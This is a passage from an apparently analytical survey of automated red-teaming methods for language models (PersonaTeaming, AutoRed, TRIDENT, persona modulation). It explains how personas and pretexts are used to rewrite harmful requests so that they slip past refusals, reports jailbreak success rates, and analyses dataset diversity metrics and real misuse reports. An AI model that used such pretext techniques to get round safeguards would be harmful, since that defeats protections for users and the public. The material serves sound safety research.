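The scoring prompt lists four considerations: the persona's background and expertise, their behaviour, how well their skills match the request, and whether they would bring an unusual angle. The judge returns a single number, and no formula sets the weight of each.

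In the bookshop example, suppose the seed is "Who took the necklace?" and the current persona is the retired teacher who runs a book club. She has a reason to ask, but not a distinctive one, and the judge gives her 0.6. The new persona is a translator working on the foreign edition, who needs to know details that ordinary readers don't, and the judge gives him 0.8. Since 0.8 ≥ 0.6, the translator replaces the teacher.

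The rewriting model then receives the seed and the translator's profile. It might write, "I am translating the chapter where the necklace disappears, and my language needs a pronoun for the thief. Should it be he or she?" The intent is nearly the same, but the request now has a plausible pretext.

Suppose the next seed is "Does the dog survive?" The judge scores the translator again, because fit depends on the seed, and this time gives him only 0.5. The new persona, a father choosing a bedtime story, also gets 0.5 and is selected because ties go to the new persona. Deng and colleagues chose this rule to favour exploration and report that it kept long runs from settling on a single high-scoring persona.

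Ties may be common because the scoring prompt describes only three points on the scale (0, 0.5 and 1), which could encourage round numbers. The new persona has another advantage because a model has just written it for this seed, while the current one may date from an earlier seed. The new persona therefore probably replaces the current one in most cases, and the comparison mainly serves to reject poor candidates.

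The score is also only a prediction. The judge assigns it from the persona and the seed, without any reply from the target, and the algorithm never adjusts it based on how the rewrites perform. The translator could score 0.8 for every seed and still not learn a single ending. RainbowPlus tests the rewrites afterwards, so a poor choice of persona wastes a batch of rewrites but does not add failed instructions to the grid.

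### How far a rewrite can move from its seed

Diao and colleagues argue that seed-based methods produce instructions too close in meaning to their seeds. This criticism fits methods that only add a cipher or a standard wrapper to a fixed request. It fits a search like RainbowPlus less well, because each round can change the risk category and successful rewrites become the starting points for later rounds. After several rounds, an instruction may have little in common with its original seed.

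In such a search, personas and categories seem to change prompts in different ways. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the seed prompt is a request for a discriminatory argument about one group. The RainbowPlus rewrite changed the group, while the rewrite with the strategist persona kept it and placed the request in a political campaign. One example is weak evidence, but it fits the design, in which the grid explicitly labels the kind of harm and the persona supplies an occupation, a motive and a setting.

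Deng and colleagues also ran persona generation without the RainbowPlus rewriting instructions. Against Qwen2.5-72B, the rewrites that used generated personas of ordinary users were similar to the seeds and to one another. They conclude that the grid is essential for preventing this. Evidently, a persona alone does not make a model change a seed prompt very much.

AutoRed's generator works from a persona alone, with no seed prompt to stay close to. It tends to write instructions about risks in that person's line of work, and the dog owner persona will probably lead to instructions about dogs. The range of subjects therefore depends on which personas are in the collection and which risks the generator associates with them.

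### Giving the role to the target

Persona modulation, which gives the role to the target, belongs to an earlier stage of this research. In 2023, Shah and colleagues measured the share of completions that a judge labelled harmful, with and without the role:

| Target model | Without a role | With a role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

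(One passage of their paper swaps the results for Claude 2 and Vicuna; the table here follows their own table and abstract.)

The 185-fold increase for GPT-4 depends on very few cases. Without a role, 0.23% of 860 completions (20 in each of 43 harm categories) were harmful, which is only two. One more would have lowered the ratio to about 122. The rate with a role is much more reliable because it comes from 1,935 completions, but it is probably too low. When Shah and colleagues checked 300 completions by hand, the judge had missed about a third of the harmful ones.

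Results on recent models are very different. Franco tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, each in six fixed disguises, one of which was a well-known kind of role-play. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Across all six disguises, 80 attempts (0.17%) succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 (0.04%) on Fable 5. Even if all of these had used role-play, its success rates would be only 1.0% and 0.2%.

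Role-play can still sometimes reverse a refusal. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) found this in three model families, even though the models continued to distinguish internally between harmful and harmless requests. An assigned role can also make a model more cautious. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), the role of a safety monitor raised the refusal rate on a set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%.

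Franco also had a model rewrite each request once, using persuasive strategies such as an appeal to authority or a hypothetical situation. This worked on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.42% to Fable 5 and 7.63% to the newer Fable 5.1. A newer attacking model wrote the requests for Fable 5.1, which may account for part of its higher rate. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when a request had a plausible professional setting. PersonaTeaming's expert personas supply similar settings, so generator-side personas may remain useful for testing models that no longer respond to stock role-play.

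### What each method needs and where new content enters

| Method | What it needs | What it holds fixed | Where new content can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT | A list of hazards and a generator without refusals | The hazard domain | The scenario, the personas and their questions |
| AutoRed | A persona collection, a weakly aligned generator, and six small models to train the verifier | The persona | The subject and wording of the question, and any revision |
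| PersonaTeaming | Seed prompts, lists of categories and styles, and access to the target | The lists, and in some runs the persona | Each new persona and each rewrite |
| Persona modulation | Harmful requests and a role for the target | The request | The target's answer |

The seeds give PersonaTeaming an advantage in record-keeping. Every HarmBench seed has a known purpose, and the grid records the category each rewrite was meant to fit, so a tester can trace how a request changed. AutoRed's instructions come with a persona and a score but are not labelled with an intended harm. Someone has to work out afterwards what harm each one involves, which is difficult when the harm is only implied.

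AutoRed's instructions are easier to reuse than PersonaTeaming's. AutoRed's selection favours questions that succeed against several models, and a tester can send the finished set to any new model. PersonaTeaming searches against one target at a time, so a tester has to repeat the search for every other target. In the first version, described in *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran 200 rounds of ten rewrites for each experimental condition, producing up to 2,000 rewrites for GPT-4o to answer and a judge to label. However, searching against a single target can find weaknesses that only that target has.

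The two approaches can also be combined, with AutoRed supplying new requests and a seed-based method disguising them. Diao and colleagues tried this with two existing jailbreak methods and two older open models. They describe the result as a consistent improvement, but in their own figures the attack success rate is lower in all four combinations, by 0.1 to 28 percentage points. The drop does not show that AutoRed's requests are poor seeds, because the original seeds were different requests that models may have been more willing to answer. Disguising an instruction that is already indirect may also add little.

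AutoRed's verifier can also become outdated, because it was trained on replies from six models released in 2024 and predicts how those models would respond. If newer models refuse different questions, its scores won't reflect the change until someone collects new replies and retrains it. PersonaTeaming avoids this problem in its final selection because the current target model responds to every rewrite that passes the similarity filter.

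## Which malicious intents the instructions reach

TRIDENT starts from a list of harms, so researchers can check how evenly its instructions cover that list. AutoRed has no such list, but its personas' occupations and attitudes give some idea of who is asking. Researchers can compare the instructions from both with records of real misuse.

### Counting categories

Wu and colleagues compared TRIDENT-CORE, the version without added jailbreak tactics, with six other datasets. These were the crowdworker data from Ganguli and colleagues (labelled HH_RLHF); the harmful part of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations; and AART, AttaQ, SAFE_RLHF and WildBreak, which mostly come from automated methods. When Llama Guard sorted the instructions in these six datasets into its 14 domains, most fell into a few, such as violent crime, non-violent crime and sexual content.

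For a finer count, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o propose categories within each domain and remove near-duplicates. GPT-4o-mini then assigned instructions from all seven datasets to the resulting categories, which include forgery, insider trading and cyberstalking. The paper reports 100 categories, but the published list has 116.

They measured the evenness of the spread with entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

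Here pᵢ is the share of instructions in category i, and k is the number of categories. The entropy H is zero when all instructions fall into one category and highest when all categories are equally common. Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of categories, which is the number of equally common categories that would produce the same entropy.

Suppose a tester sorts questions for the bookshop's chatbot into four categories: the culprit, the motive, the victim and the final twist. If each category has 25% of the questions, H is 2 and the effective number is 4. If 70% are about the culprit and 10% about each of the others, H falls to 1.36 and the effective number to 2.6, even though all four categories still have questions.

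TRIDENT-CORE has an entropy of 6.21, so its effective number is 2^6.21, or about 74. The other six datasets range from 5.08 to 5.56, or about 34 to 47 effective categories. (The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, but with natural logarithms 100 categories could not produce a value above 4.6.)

Wu and colleagues also report the variance of the category counts, which is 557 for TRIDENT-CORE and between 1,258 and 2,376 for the others. They probably counted only a sample of the instructions. If they had counted all 26,311, the average category would hold more than 200, and a variance of 557 would mean an almost perfectly even spread, with an entropy higher than 6.21. The reported variance and entropy are consistent only if the count covered at most about 4,000 instructions, in which case many categories would contain only a couple of dozen.

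The category list also affects the result, because some of its entries overlap, such as racial discrimination and colour discrimination. If 4% of a dataset concerned race and the labelling model split it equally between them, the effective number would rise from 74 to 76 without any new intent. One such pair makes little difference, but several would have a larger effect.

Some entries are sensitive subjects rather than malicious intents. The self-harm domain includes clinical depression, and the sexual content domain includes sex education material and the exploration of sexual orientation. A chatbot can give a dangerous answer to someone who is depressed, but the person asking has no wish to harm anyone else. Counting these entries as intents makes the range of wrongdoing look wider than it is.

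### The same datasets under other lists

The 100 categories give TRIDENT a home advantage, because GPT-4o derived them from the domains that TRIDENT was built to cover. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted the datasets again under two lists from other researchers. One has seven categories: bullying, discrimination, hate, sexual content, profanity, self-harm and violence. The other has eight, including crime, extremism, data privacy and cybersecurity. Applying the entropy formula to the published shares gives these effective numbers:

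| Dataset | 100 categories | 7 categories | 8 categories | Share labelled violence (7-category list) | Share labelled crime (8-category list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 37 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 86% | 81% |
| AttaQ | 34 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 78% | 60% |
| SAFE_RLHF | 38 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 67% | 70% |
| HH_RLHF | 46 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 55% | 49% |
| WildBreak | 45 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 22% | 29% |
| WildChat, harmful part | 47 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 9% | 1% |
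| TRIDENT-CORE | 74 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 28% | 21% |

TRIDENT-CORE's instructions are spread most evenly across the categories in all three lists, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on the dataset's own categories. Its lead over the next dataset is smaller on the outside lists, partly because datasets can differ less when a list has few categories.

The order of the other datasets does depend on which category list is used. WildChat comes second under the 100 categories but falls well behind WildBreak under the other two lists. More than half of WildChat's harmful instructions are sexual, and the 100-category list has ten entries for adult sexual content alone, so one broad interest can be counted as several. The eight-category list has no main heading for sexual content, and 61% of WildChat's instructions fell under "inappropriate suggestions".

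AART is clearly lopsided, but its 86% share for violence may cover crime of all kinds. The seven-category list has no place for fraud, theft or forgery, yet its shares add up to 100%. Datasets with a high share of violence on that list tend to have a similar share of crime on the other, so the labelling model probably used "violence" for crime in general.

### Whether the instructions leave the original domains

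Wu and colleagues also claim that persona-to-persona expansion takes the dataset beyond Llama Guard's 14 domains. Sorting the instructions into the 100 categories cannot test this claim, because every category falls within those domains and an instruction about anything else would receive the nearest label.

The outside lists provide somewhat better evidence. About 12% of TRIDENT-CORE falls under bullying and 11% under profanity, and neither has its own domain in Llama Guard's list. But these labels may not reflect new intents, since Llama Guard might class an insult about a classmate's religion as hate while another list classes it as bullying. TRIDENT's filter also makes it likely that nearly all the instructions fit at least one of the original domains.

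As further support, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to extract the intent of each instruction, then mapped the intents in two dimensions by meaning. TRIDENT-CORE overlapped with the other datasets and also spread into areas where they had nothing. This suggests it contains intents the others lack, but these could all belong to familiar domains, as insider trading belongs to non-violent crime. The domains are very broad. On a similar map of the full instructions, the two general crime domains were scattered across the whole area, while each of the other 12 formed distinct clusters.

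A better test would have people read a sample of the instructions and flag any that fit none of the 14 domains. They could then check whether the flagged instructions came more often from expanded personas than from personas inferred directly from a scenario. Wu and colleagues had human evaluators grade data quality and the safety of the fine-tuned models, but not sort instructions by domain.

Other teams have the same difficulty. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of red-teamers, found that people who reuse a dataset often adopt its definitions of harm, and that filtering with a classifier adds the classifier's definitions. One participant selected prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool, then kept those whose responses Llama Guard classified as harmful. Prompts about a harm that neither tool covers would have been unlikely to pass both filters.

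### Criminals and professionals

Without intent labels, AutoRed's instructions have no comparable entropy. Diao and colleagues looked at the personas instead. They sorted the 820 instructions in AutoRed-Hard, the strongest set, by the persona's industry, level of skill and attitude:

| Attribute | Shares of AutoRed-Hard |
|---|---|
| Industry | Healthcare and wellness 21%, construction 19%, manufacturing 14%, others 45% |
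| Skill | Advanced 50%, beginner 7%, the rest in between or unclassified |
| Attitude | Neutral 49%, positive 47%, negative 2.4% |

Only about 20 of the strongest instructions came from personas with a negative attitude. It would be easy to conclude that friendly experts are the most effective attackers, but the figures do not show this, because Diao and colleagues do not report how common each type was among the 200,000 personas they started with. The useful comparison would be:

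over-representation = share among the strongest instructions / share among all personas

If 21% of all the personas worked in healthcare, healthcare personas would be as common among the strongest instructions as in the pool, and the occupation would have made no difference. If 7% did, they would be three times as common among the strongest instructions. Hostile people are probably rare in a general persona collection, so their share of the pool may be close to 2.4%.

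The judge could also count replies as unsafe more often for some industries than for others. Llama Guard's hazards include specialised medical, legal and financial advice, so a reply to a health question can be counted as unsafe for one more reason, whether or not it is actually harmful.

Even so, the people in the table are very different from TRIDENT's personas. Many of TRIDENT's personas are openly criminal, like the hacker, and their questions usually state the harm. AutoRed's personas are mostly ordinary professionals, and the risk in their questions is implicit. In one example from Diao and colleagues, an engineer who maintains satellite systems asks about overlooked security flaws in common communication protocols. GPT-4o replied with a list of weaknesses and a fix for each. An attacker could use this list to choose a target, even though an engineer would need it to protect a satellite.

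In the simpler case of the sold-out concert, Marco, the dishonest steward, asks how to sell one seat to two people. A technician at the same hall asks what the ticket scanners do when they lose their connection. The technician would ask the same question whether preparing for a power cut or planning to let in a friend with a copied ticket.

Marco's request tests only whether the chatbot can recognise a stated intent and decline, while the technician's tests whether it can notice a possible misuse and decide how much detail is reasonable. Flatly refusing the technician could itself be a mistake. A model might therefore appear safe on a dataset made up mostly of criminals when it has only learned to recognise obvious malice.

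The difference in style comes from AutoRed's prompt as well as the persona. The prompt tells the generator to be implicit and indirect, so a criminal persona in the same pipeline would probably also ask more guarded questions.

Real wrongdoers also seem guarded about their intent. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, and found an unusual number of openly incriminating phrases that even unskilled bad actors rarely use. The October update of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. OpenAI's models refused clearly malicious requests, but Russian-speaking malware developers asked instead for separate pieces of code, which they probably assembled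 elsewhere.

Those requests look more like the technician's than Marco's, but AutoRed would also miss many of them. It selects questions whose answers a judge is likely to call unsafe, and each answer in the gray zone can be harmless by itself. The harm comes from combining several answers, which a dataset of single questions cannot represent.

### What people have asked chatbots to do

The largest public record of real requests looks very different from TRIDENT's even spread. For *WildChat* (2024), researchers offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to have their conversations published, and collected more than a million conversations. At least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged 10.5% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.7%.

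OpenAI's moderation tool classified 89% of the toxic messages as sexual. Violence appeared in 0.79% of all messages, harassment in 0.70%, hate in 0.14% and self-harm in 0.05%. In the harmful part that Wu and colleagues used, 55% of the instructions were sexual and 20% were profane under the seven-category list. Only 13% of TRIDENT-CORE is sexual.

However, the moderation tool's five categories leave out fraud, hacking and privacy violations. The tool would probably not count a request for help with a polite phishing email, so WildChat's figures describe the mix of offensive content better than the mix of harmful intents.

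The service's users were also unusual. It required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid elsewhere, and links to it circulated on certain Reddit forums. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind but notes that heavy users dominate it. For example, 211 users sent a single jailbreak prompt for erotic stories 3,903 times, an average of more than 18 times each. Counting messages therefore exaggerates how common the interests of a few heavy users are.

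A later and larger release does not solve these problems. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the version it used, with 3.2 million conversations, leaves out another 1.54 million that were toxic. The omitted conversations are about a third of the full collection and the part that matters here. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and excluded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the activity that was not real conversation.

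AI developers' own reports contain hardly any erotica. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists ten cases, five of them covert influence operations, where people spread political messages while hiding who they are. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, has four more, along with scams and a case labelled "virtual targeting". Both cases in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and both in its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, are influence operations. Of the 29 case headings in these reports and the October 2025 update, fifteen are covert influence operations, five are cyber operations and five are scams.

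TRIDENT's coverage is weak for political messages that disguise their source, because Llama Guard's list has domains for defamation and false information about voting but none for this kind of deception. In one of the June 2026 cases, operators in China posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for short comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, some of them based on legitimate local reporting. The operators also used invented personas, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, to make their posts look independent. Llama Guard would probably label a request for such comments safe, and TRIDENT's filter would then remove it.

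Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). TRIDENT's list has entries for most of these, such as unauthorised surveillance and biological weapons, but none for distillation.

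The developers' reports do not measure how common each kind of misuse is, either. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. It does not divide that number by type of harm, and the reasons for bans include using Claude from unsupported regions, so most of them may have nothing to do with harmful requests. The same page lists 15,079 child-safety reports to the US clearing house for such cases. Most were for uploaded files that matched known abuse material, a kind of misuse that a dataset of written instructions would not include.

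WildChat and the company reports therefore differ partly because their methods detect different kinds of misuse. A moderation tool with a category for sexual content finds a lot of it among anonymous users, and investigators who track state-backed groups find influence operations. Neither source gives the true proportions of each kind of misuse, which a red-teaming dataset would need to match real misuse.

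### Coverage, frequency and severity

An even spread means that a dataset has a similar number of tests for many categories. It doesn't measure how often people attempt each kind of harm or how much damage they cause when they succeed.

The three can produce very different results. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot can fail by revealing a book's ending or a customer's address. Real customers who try to misuse it want an ending 90% of the time and an address 10%. The chatbot reveals endings in 20% of attempts and addresses in 2%.

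- With an even set of tests, the attack success rate is (20% + 2%) / 2 = 11%.
- Weighted by how often people try, it is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%.
- If the shop considers one leaked address as bad as 100 spoiled endings, the expected harm per attempt is 0.9 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.18 from endings and 0.1 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.20 from addresses.

Addresses make up only about 1% of the successful attempts but more than half of the harm. Neither success rate would have revealed that.

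Real cases show a similar gap between frequency and severity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. It matched each account's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and scored the account's risk from 0 to 100. Malware development was the most common activity, with 560 accounts. Only 54 accounts used the model to move from one compromised machine to others in the same network, but no other technique was as strong a sign of high risk. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

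The number of techniques used was a poor guide to danger. One espionage group received the maximum score of 100 while using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had an AI agent carry out many stages of the attack in sequence, and the catalogue had no entry for this. Guru and colleagues could place all 13,873 recorded actions in the catalogue, but the categories alone did not show what made this group dangerous.

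Other misuse is frequent but achieves little. OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations on a separate scale from their frequency. It put its June 2026 cases in the lowest category because the posts stayed on one platform and few people responded to them.

Treating all categories equally is also a choice about their importance. In TRIDENT that choice is almost accidental, because it depends on how finely GPT-4o divided each domain. The published entries include ten for adult sexual content, eight for indiscriminate weapons and six for child sexual exploitation, so a perfectly even dataset would have more requests for adult sexual content than for either of the others.

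Copying the proportions of real use would create a worse problem for rare harms. A set of 3,000 instructions with WildChat's mix of toxic content would have fewer than 30 on self-harm, and none chosen to test for biological weapons. An even spread at least gives a developer enough examples to notice a failure in a rare category. (Whether training on such a spread makes a model safer is a different question, which Wu and colleagues tested by fine-tuning.)

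Developers can keep the even spread and still account for frequency and severity if they report an attack success rate for each category. Anyone with better information about real misuse can then reweight the results, which a single overall rate does not allow.

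## Measuring repetition and variety

A dataset's instructions can be spread evenly over a hundred kinds of harm and still include nearly the same request many times within each kind. Intent entropy does not measure this repetition, so researchers also compare the texts themselves. Some measures compare wording and others compare meaning, and they can give different results for the same pair of instructions.

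### Shared words and phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "Who took the necklace" contains four 1-grams, three 2-grams, two 3-grams and one 4-gram. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many n-grams of one text (the candidate) also occur in another (the reference):

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that occur in the reference. B is 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference, in which case it is e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the word counts of the reference and the candidate. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical texts.

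In the bookshop test, revealing an ending and revealing someone's address are two different harms. BLEU treats questions about them as follows:

| Pair of questions | Same request? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "Who took the necklace?" and "Which character turns out to be the thief?" | Yes | 0 |
| "Who took the necklace?" and "Please tell me in one sentence who took the necklace." | Yes | 0.22 or 0.26, depending on which is the candidate |
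| "Please tell me in one sentence who took the necklace." and "Please tell me in one sentence where the author lives." | No | 0.54 |

For the last pair, the four shares are 7/10, 5/9, 4/8 and 3/7, because the two questions start with the same words. A filter with a threshold of 0.4 would keep all three ways of asking for the thief but delete the only question about an address.

In the middle pair, adding six words around an unchanged question lowers the score from 1 to about a quarter. A persona's self-introduction at the start of an instruction would have the same effect.

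Self-BLEU extends the comparison to a whole dataset:

Self-BLEU = the average of BLEU(i, j) over all pairs of different texts i and j

Self-BLEU is 0.26 for the three questions "Who took the necklace?", "Please tell me in one sentence who took the necklace" and "Please tell me in one sentence where the author lives". A lower value means less repeated wording, but in a large dataset the average can be low even when many instructions are copies. For example, if 1,000 instructions consist of 500 unrelated ones and an exact copy of each, every instruction matches only one of the other 999, so Self-BLEU would be about 0.001.

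Some researchers instead compare each text with all the others at once. The same dataset would then score 1, because every phrase in it also occurs in another text. A Self-BLEU score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which version it uses.

Ordinary text scores close to zero on Self-BLEU, which compares texts pair by pair. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) applied several measures, including Self-BLEU, to news articles and to summaries by six models. The articles scored at most 0.003, and the summaries scored between 0 and 0.047. Text length had little effect on Self-BLEU, an advantage over many other measures.

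Deng and colleagues measure diversity in PersonaTeaming as 1 − Self-BLEU, counting only single words. This measure treats "The gardener robbed the countess" and "The countess robbed the gardener" as identical. Single words also overlap far more often than phrases do, so these scores are not comparable with scores based on longer n-grams.

### How TRIDENT removes near-copies

TRIDENT's filter uses BLEU to compare each new instruction with those it has already kept. Wu and colleagues do not report the threshold for dropping an instruction, either in the main text or in the appendices. Without it, other researchers cannot repeat the filtering or tell how similar two surviving instructions may be.

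Each retained instruction had to pass a comparison with every one kept before it, so the final 26,311 instructions alone required

26,311 × 26,310 / 2 ≈ 346 million pairs.

The rejected instructions require additional comparisons. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimates that all-pairs scores for about 50,000 instructions would take between 48 and 800 hours, depending on the measure. At the same speed, TRIDENT's 346 million pairs would take about 13 to 220 hours. This is slow but possible, and a team could divide the work among several machines.

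The result also depends on the order of the instructions. Suppose instruction B resembles both A and C, but A and C do not resemble each other. If B comes first, the filter drops A and C. If A comes first, the filter drops B and keeps C.

The filter and the later evaluation measure the same kind of overlap, so TRIDENT-CORE should do well on Self-BLEU. It scores 0.04, but so do HH_RLHF and WildChat, which contain instructions written by people. The other four datasets score between 0.05 and 0.13. Wu and colleagues do not say which version of Self-BLEU they used, though such low scores suggest that they compared instructions in pairs. If so, 0.04 means only that two randomly chosen instructions share few phrases.

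### Counting different words

The type-token ratio measures the range of vocabulary:

type-token ratio = number of distinct words / total number of words

"Who took the necklace?" has four distinct words out of four, a ratio of 1. Adding "Who hid the necklace?" gives five out of eight, or 0.63, and adding "Who found the necklace?" gives six out of twelve, or 0.5. Each question introduces a new verb, yet the ratio falls because the other words recur. Longer texts and larger datasets therefore score lower even when they are no more repetitive.

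TRIDENT-CORE's type-token ratio of 0.18 must have been calculated from a sample. Its instructions average about 59 tokens, so a ratio of 0.18 over all 26,311 would require about 277,000 distinct words, far more than an ordinary English vocabulary. Wu and colleagues do not report the sample size or whether it was the same for every dataset.

One way to reduce the effect of length is to calculate the ratio in short stretches of text of equal size and average the results. Wu and colleagues call this version MATTR. They also report the entropy of the words and two other vocabulary measures, ATTR and LDI, whose formulas they don't give.

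| Measure | TRIDENT-CORE | Best of the other six datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.04 (HH_RLHF, WildChat) | Tie |
| Type-token ratio | 0.18 | 0.15 (WildBreak) | Ahead |
| ATTR | 1.00 | 1.00 (HH_RLHF, SAFE_RLHF) | Tie |
| MATTR | 0.55 | 0.56 (WildBreak) | Behind |
| LDI | 38.65 | 46.22 (WildChat) | Behind |
| Word entropy | 10.21 | 10.01 (WildBreak) | Ahead |

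TRIDENT-CORE has one of the more varied vocabularies among the datasets, but not clearly the most varied. It leads on the plain type-token ratio but not on MATTR, which controls for length. MATTR may favour WildBreak, whose instructions average 24 tokens, because a 50-word window would cover about two instructions, often on different subjects.

### Comparing meanings

To compare meaning, researchers use embeddings, the vectors that Ge and colleagues also used to remove near-identical personas. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Diao and colleagues measure AutoRed's variety as an average embedding distance:

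D = 1 − (cos₁ + cos₂ + … + cosₙ) / n

Here cosᵢ is the cosine similarity of pair i, and n is the number of pairs. If three questions have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and D is 0.6, even though two of the questions are nearly the same. In the dataset of 500 instructions and 500 copies, the copies would lower D by only about 0.1%.

Diao and colleagues calculated D between the instructions that each method produced, and between those instructions and seed prompts:

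| Method | Distance among its own instructions | Distance from seed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRed-Hard | 0.828 | 0.925 |
| AutoRed-Medium | 0.797 | 0.887 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.666 | 0.882 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.652 | 0.908 |
| AutoDAN | 0.501 | 0.783 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0.776 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.291 | 0.745 |

AutoRed-Hard scores 0.83 on variety, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline. The distances from seeds are harder to interpret. Diao and colleagues define them as the shift between an instruction and its "corresponding seed prompt", but AutoRed has no seeds, and they do not explain which prompts they used instead. Any two unrelated texts would be far apart anyway. Even so, GPTFuzzer, which starts from seeds, has a larger distance than AutoRed-Medium.

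The 0.83 also reflects differences between personas, because AutoRed puts a description of the persona at the start of every finished instruction. For example, "I am a retired teacher who runs a book club. Who took the necklace?" and "I am a diver who repairs oil rigs. Who took the necklace?" make the same request, but the different persona descriptions move their embeddings apart.

Baselines such as CodeChameleon put every request into a similar wrapper, and the shared text makes the embeddings more similar. Diao and colleagues attribute the low scores of several baselines to templates and fixed patterns. Part of AutoRed's lead may therefore come from the text around the baselines' requests rather than from the requests themselves.

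AutoRed reports no score with the persona sentences removed, so it is unknown how much of its lead in D comes from them. Some of the lead is probably real, since a dog owner and a satellite engineer ask about different things. Recalculating D on the bare requests, for both AutoRed and the baselines, would show how much. A useful control would attach all the personas to one fixed question, so that any distance between the prompts came from the persona sentences alone.

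Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar distortion in *Breaking Homogeneity*. They asked a model to play various personas and suggest unusual uses for everyday objects. As a control, they gave it personas full of invented words, which it copied into its answers, as in "shield from *nasnorn* rain". Such words fall in sparse regions of the embedding space and increase every distance without adding an idea, so Moon and colleagues deleted them before measuring.

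Wu and colleagues also report cluster inertia, which measures how far texts lie from the centres of the groups they fall into:

inertia = d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²

Here dᵢ is the distance from text i to the centre of its group. Suppose four questions lie on a line at positions 1, 3, 8 and 10. With two groups, the centres are at 2 and 9, each question is 1 away from its centre, and the inertia is 4. With one group, the centre is at 5.5 and the same questions have an inertia of 53. Copying each question once would double the inertia, so exact repetition can make a dataset look more varied.

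TRIDENT-CORE has an inertia of 56.51, higher than WildBreak's 49.72, but Wu and colleagues give neither the number of groups nor the number of texts. On their two-dimensional map, TRIDENT-CORE covers more area than the other six datasets together. The map uses t-SNE, which tends to keep similar texts close together but does not preserve larger distances, so the area is weak evidence of variety.

### PersonaTeaming's mutation distances

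Deng and colleagues wanted to know whether successful rewrites succeed for different reasons. For each successful rewrite, they find the unsuccessful one with the nearest embedding and subtract:

change = embedding of the successful rewrite − embedding of the nearest unsuccessful one

Distance_Nearest compares embedding differences, each meant to capture the small change that turned a safe reply into an unsafe one. It is the average straight-line distance between all pairs of these differences. Distance_Seed is calculated the same way, except that each difference is found by subtracting the embedding of the original seed prompt.

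A two-dimensional example shows what Distance_Nearest adds. Suppose one successful question is at (4, 2) and its nearest failure is at (3, 2), so the change is (1, 0). Another successful question is at (1, 5) and its nearest failure is at (1, 4), so the change is (0, 1). The distance between the two changes is √2, about 1.41. If the failure near the second question were at (0, 5) instead, both changes would be (1, 0) and the distance would be 0. The two questions would still be far apart, but the same kind of edit would have made both succeed.

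Distance_Seed has a weakness that follows from its formula. Suppose the search collapsed and turned every seed into the same rewrite, with embedding p. For two seeds with embeddings s₁ and s₂, the difference between the changes would be

(p − s₁) − (p − s₂) = s₂ − s₁.

Distance_Seed would then equal the average distance between the seeds. For embeddings of length 1, unrelated seeds are about 1.4 apart, so a search that produced only one instruction could score about 1.4. Deng and colleagues report higher values, between 1.65 and 1.85, for their experimental conditions, but much of each score may reflect the variety of the HarmBench seeds. Distance_Nearest does not have this problem, since identical rewrites would have the same nearest failure and score 0.

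### Independent tests of persona prompting

The results so far come from teams evaluating their own methods. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested other researchers' claims about personas, using ordinary requests instead of harmful ones.

One of their main measures is the compression ratio. A compression program such as gzip shortens repeated strings, so repetitive text shrinks more:

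compression ratio = original size / compressed size

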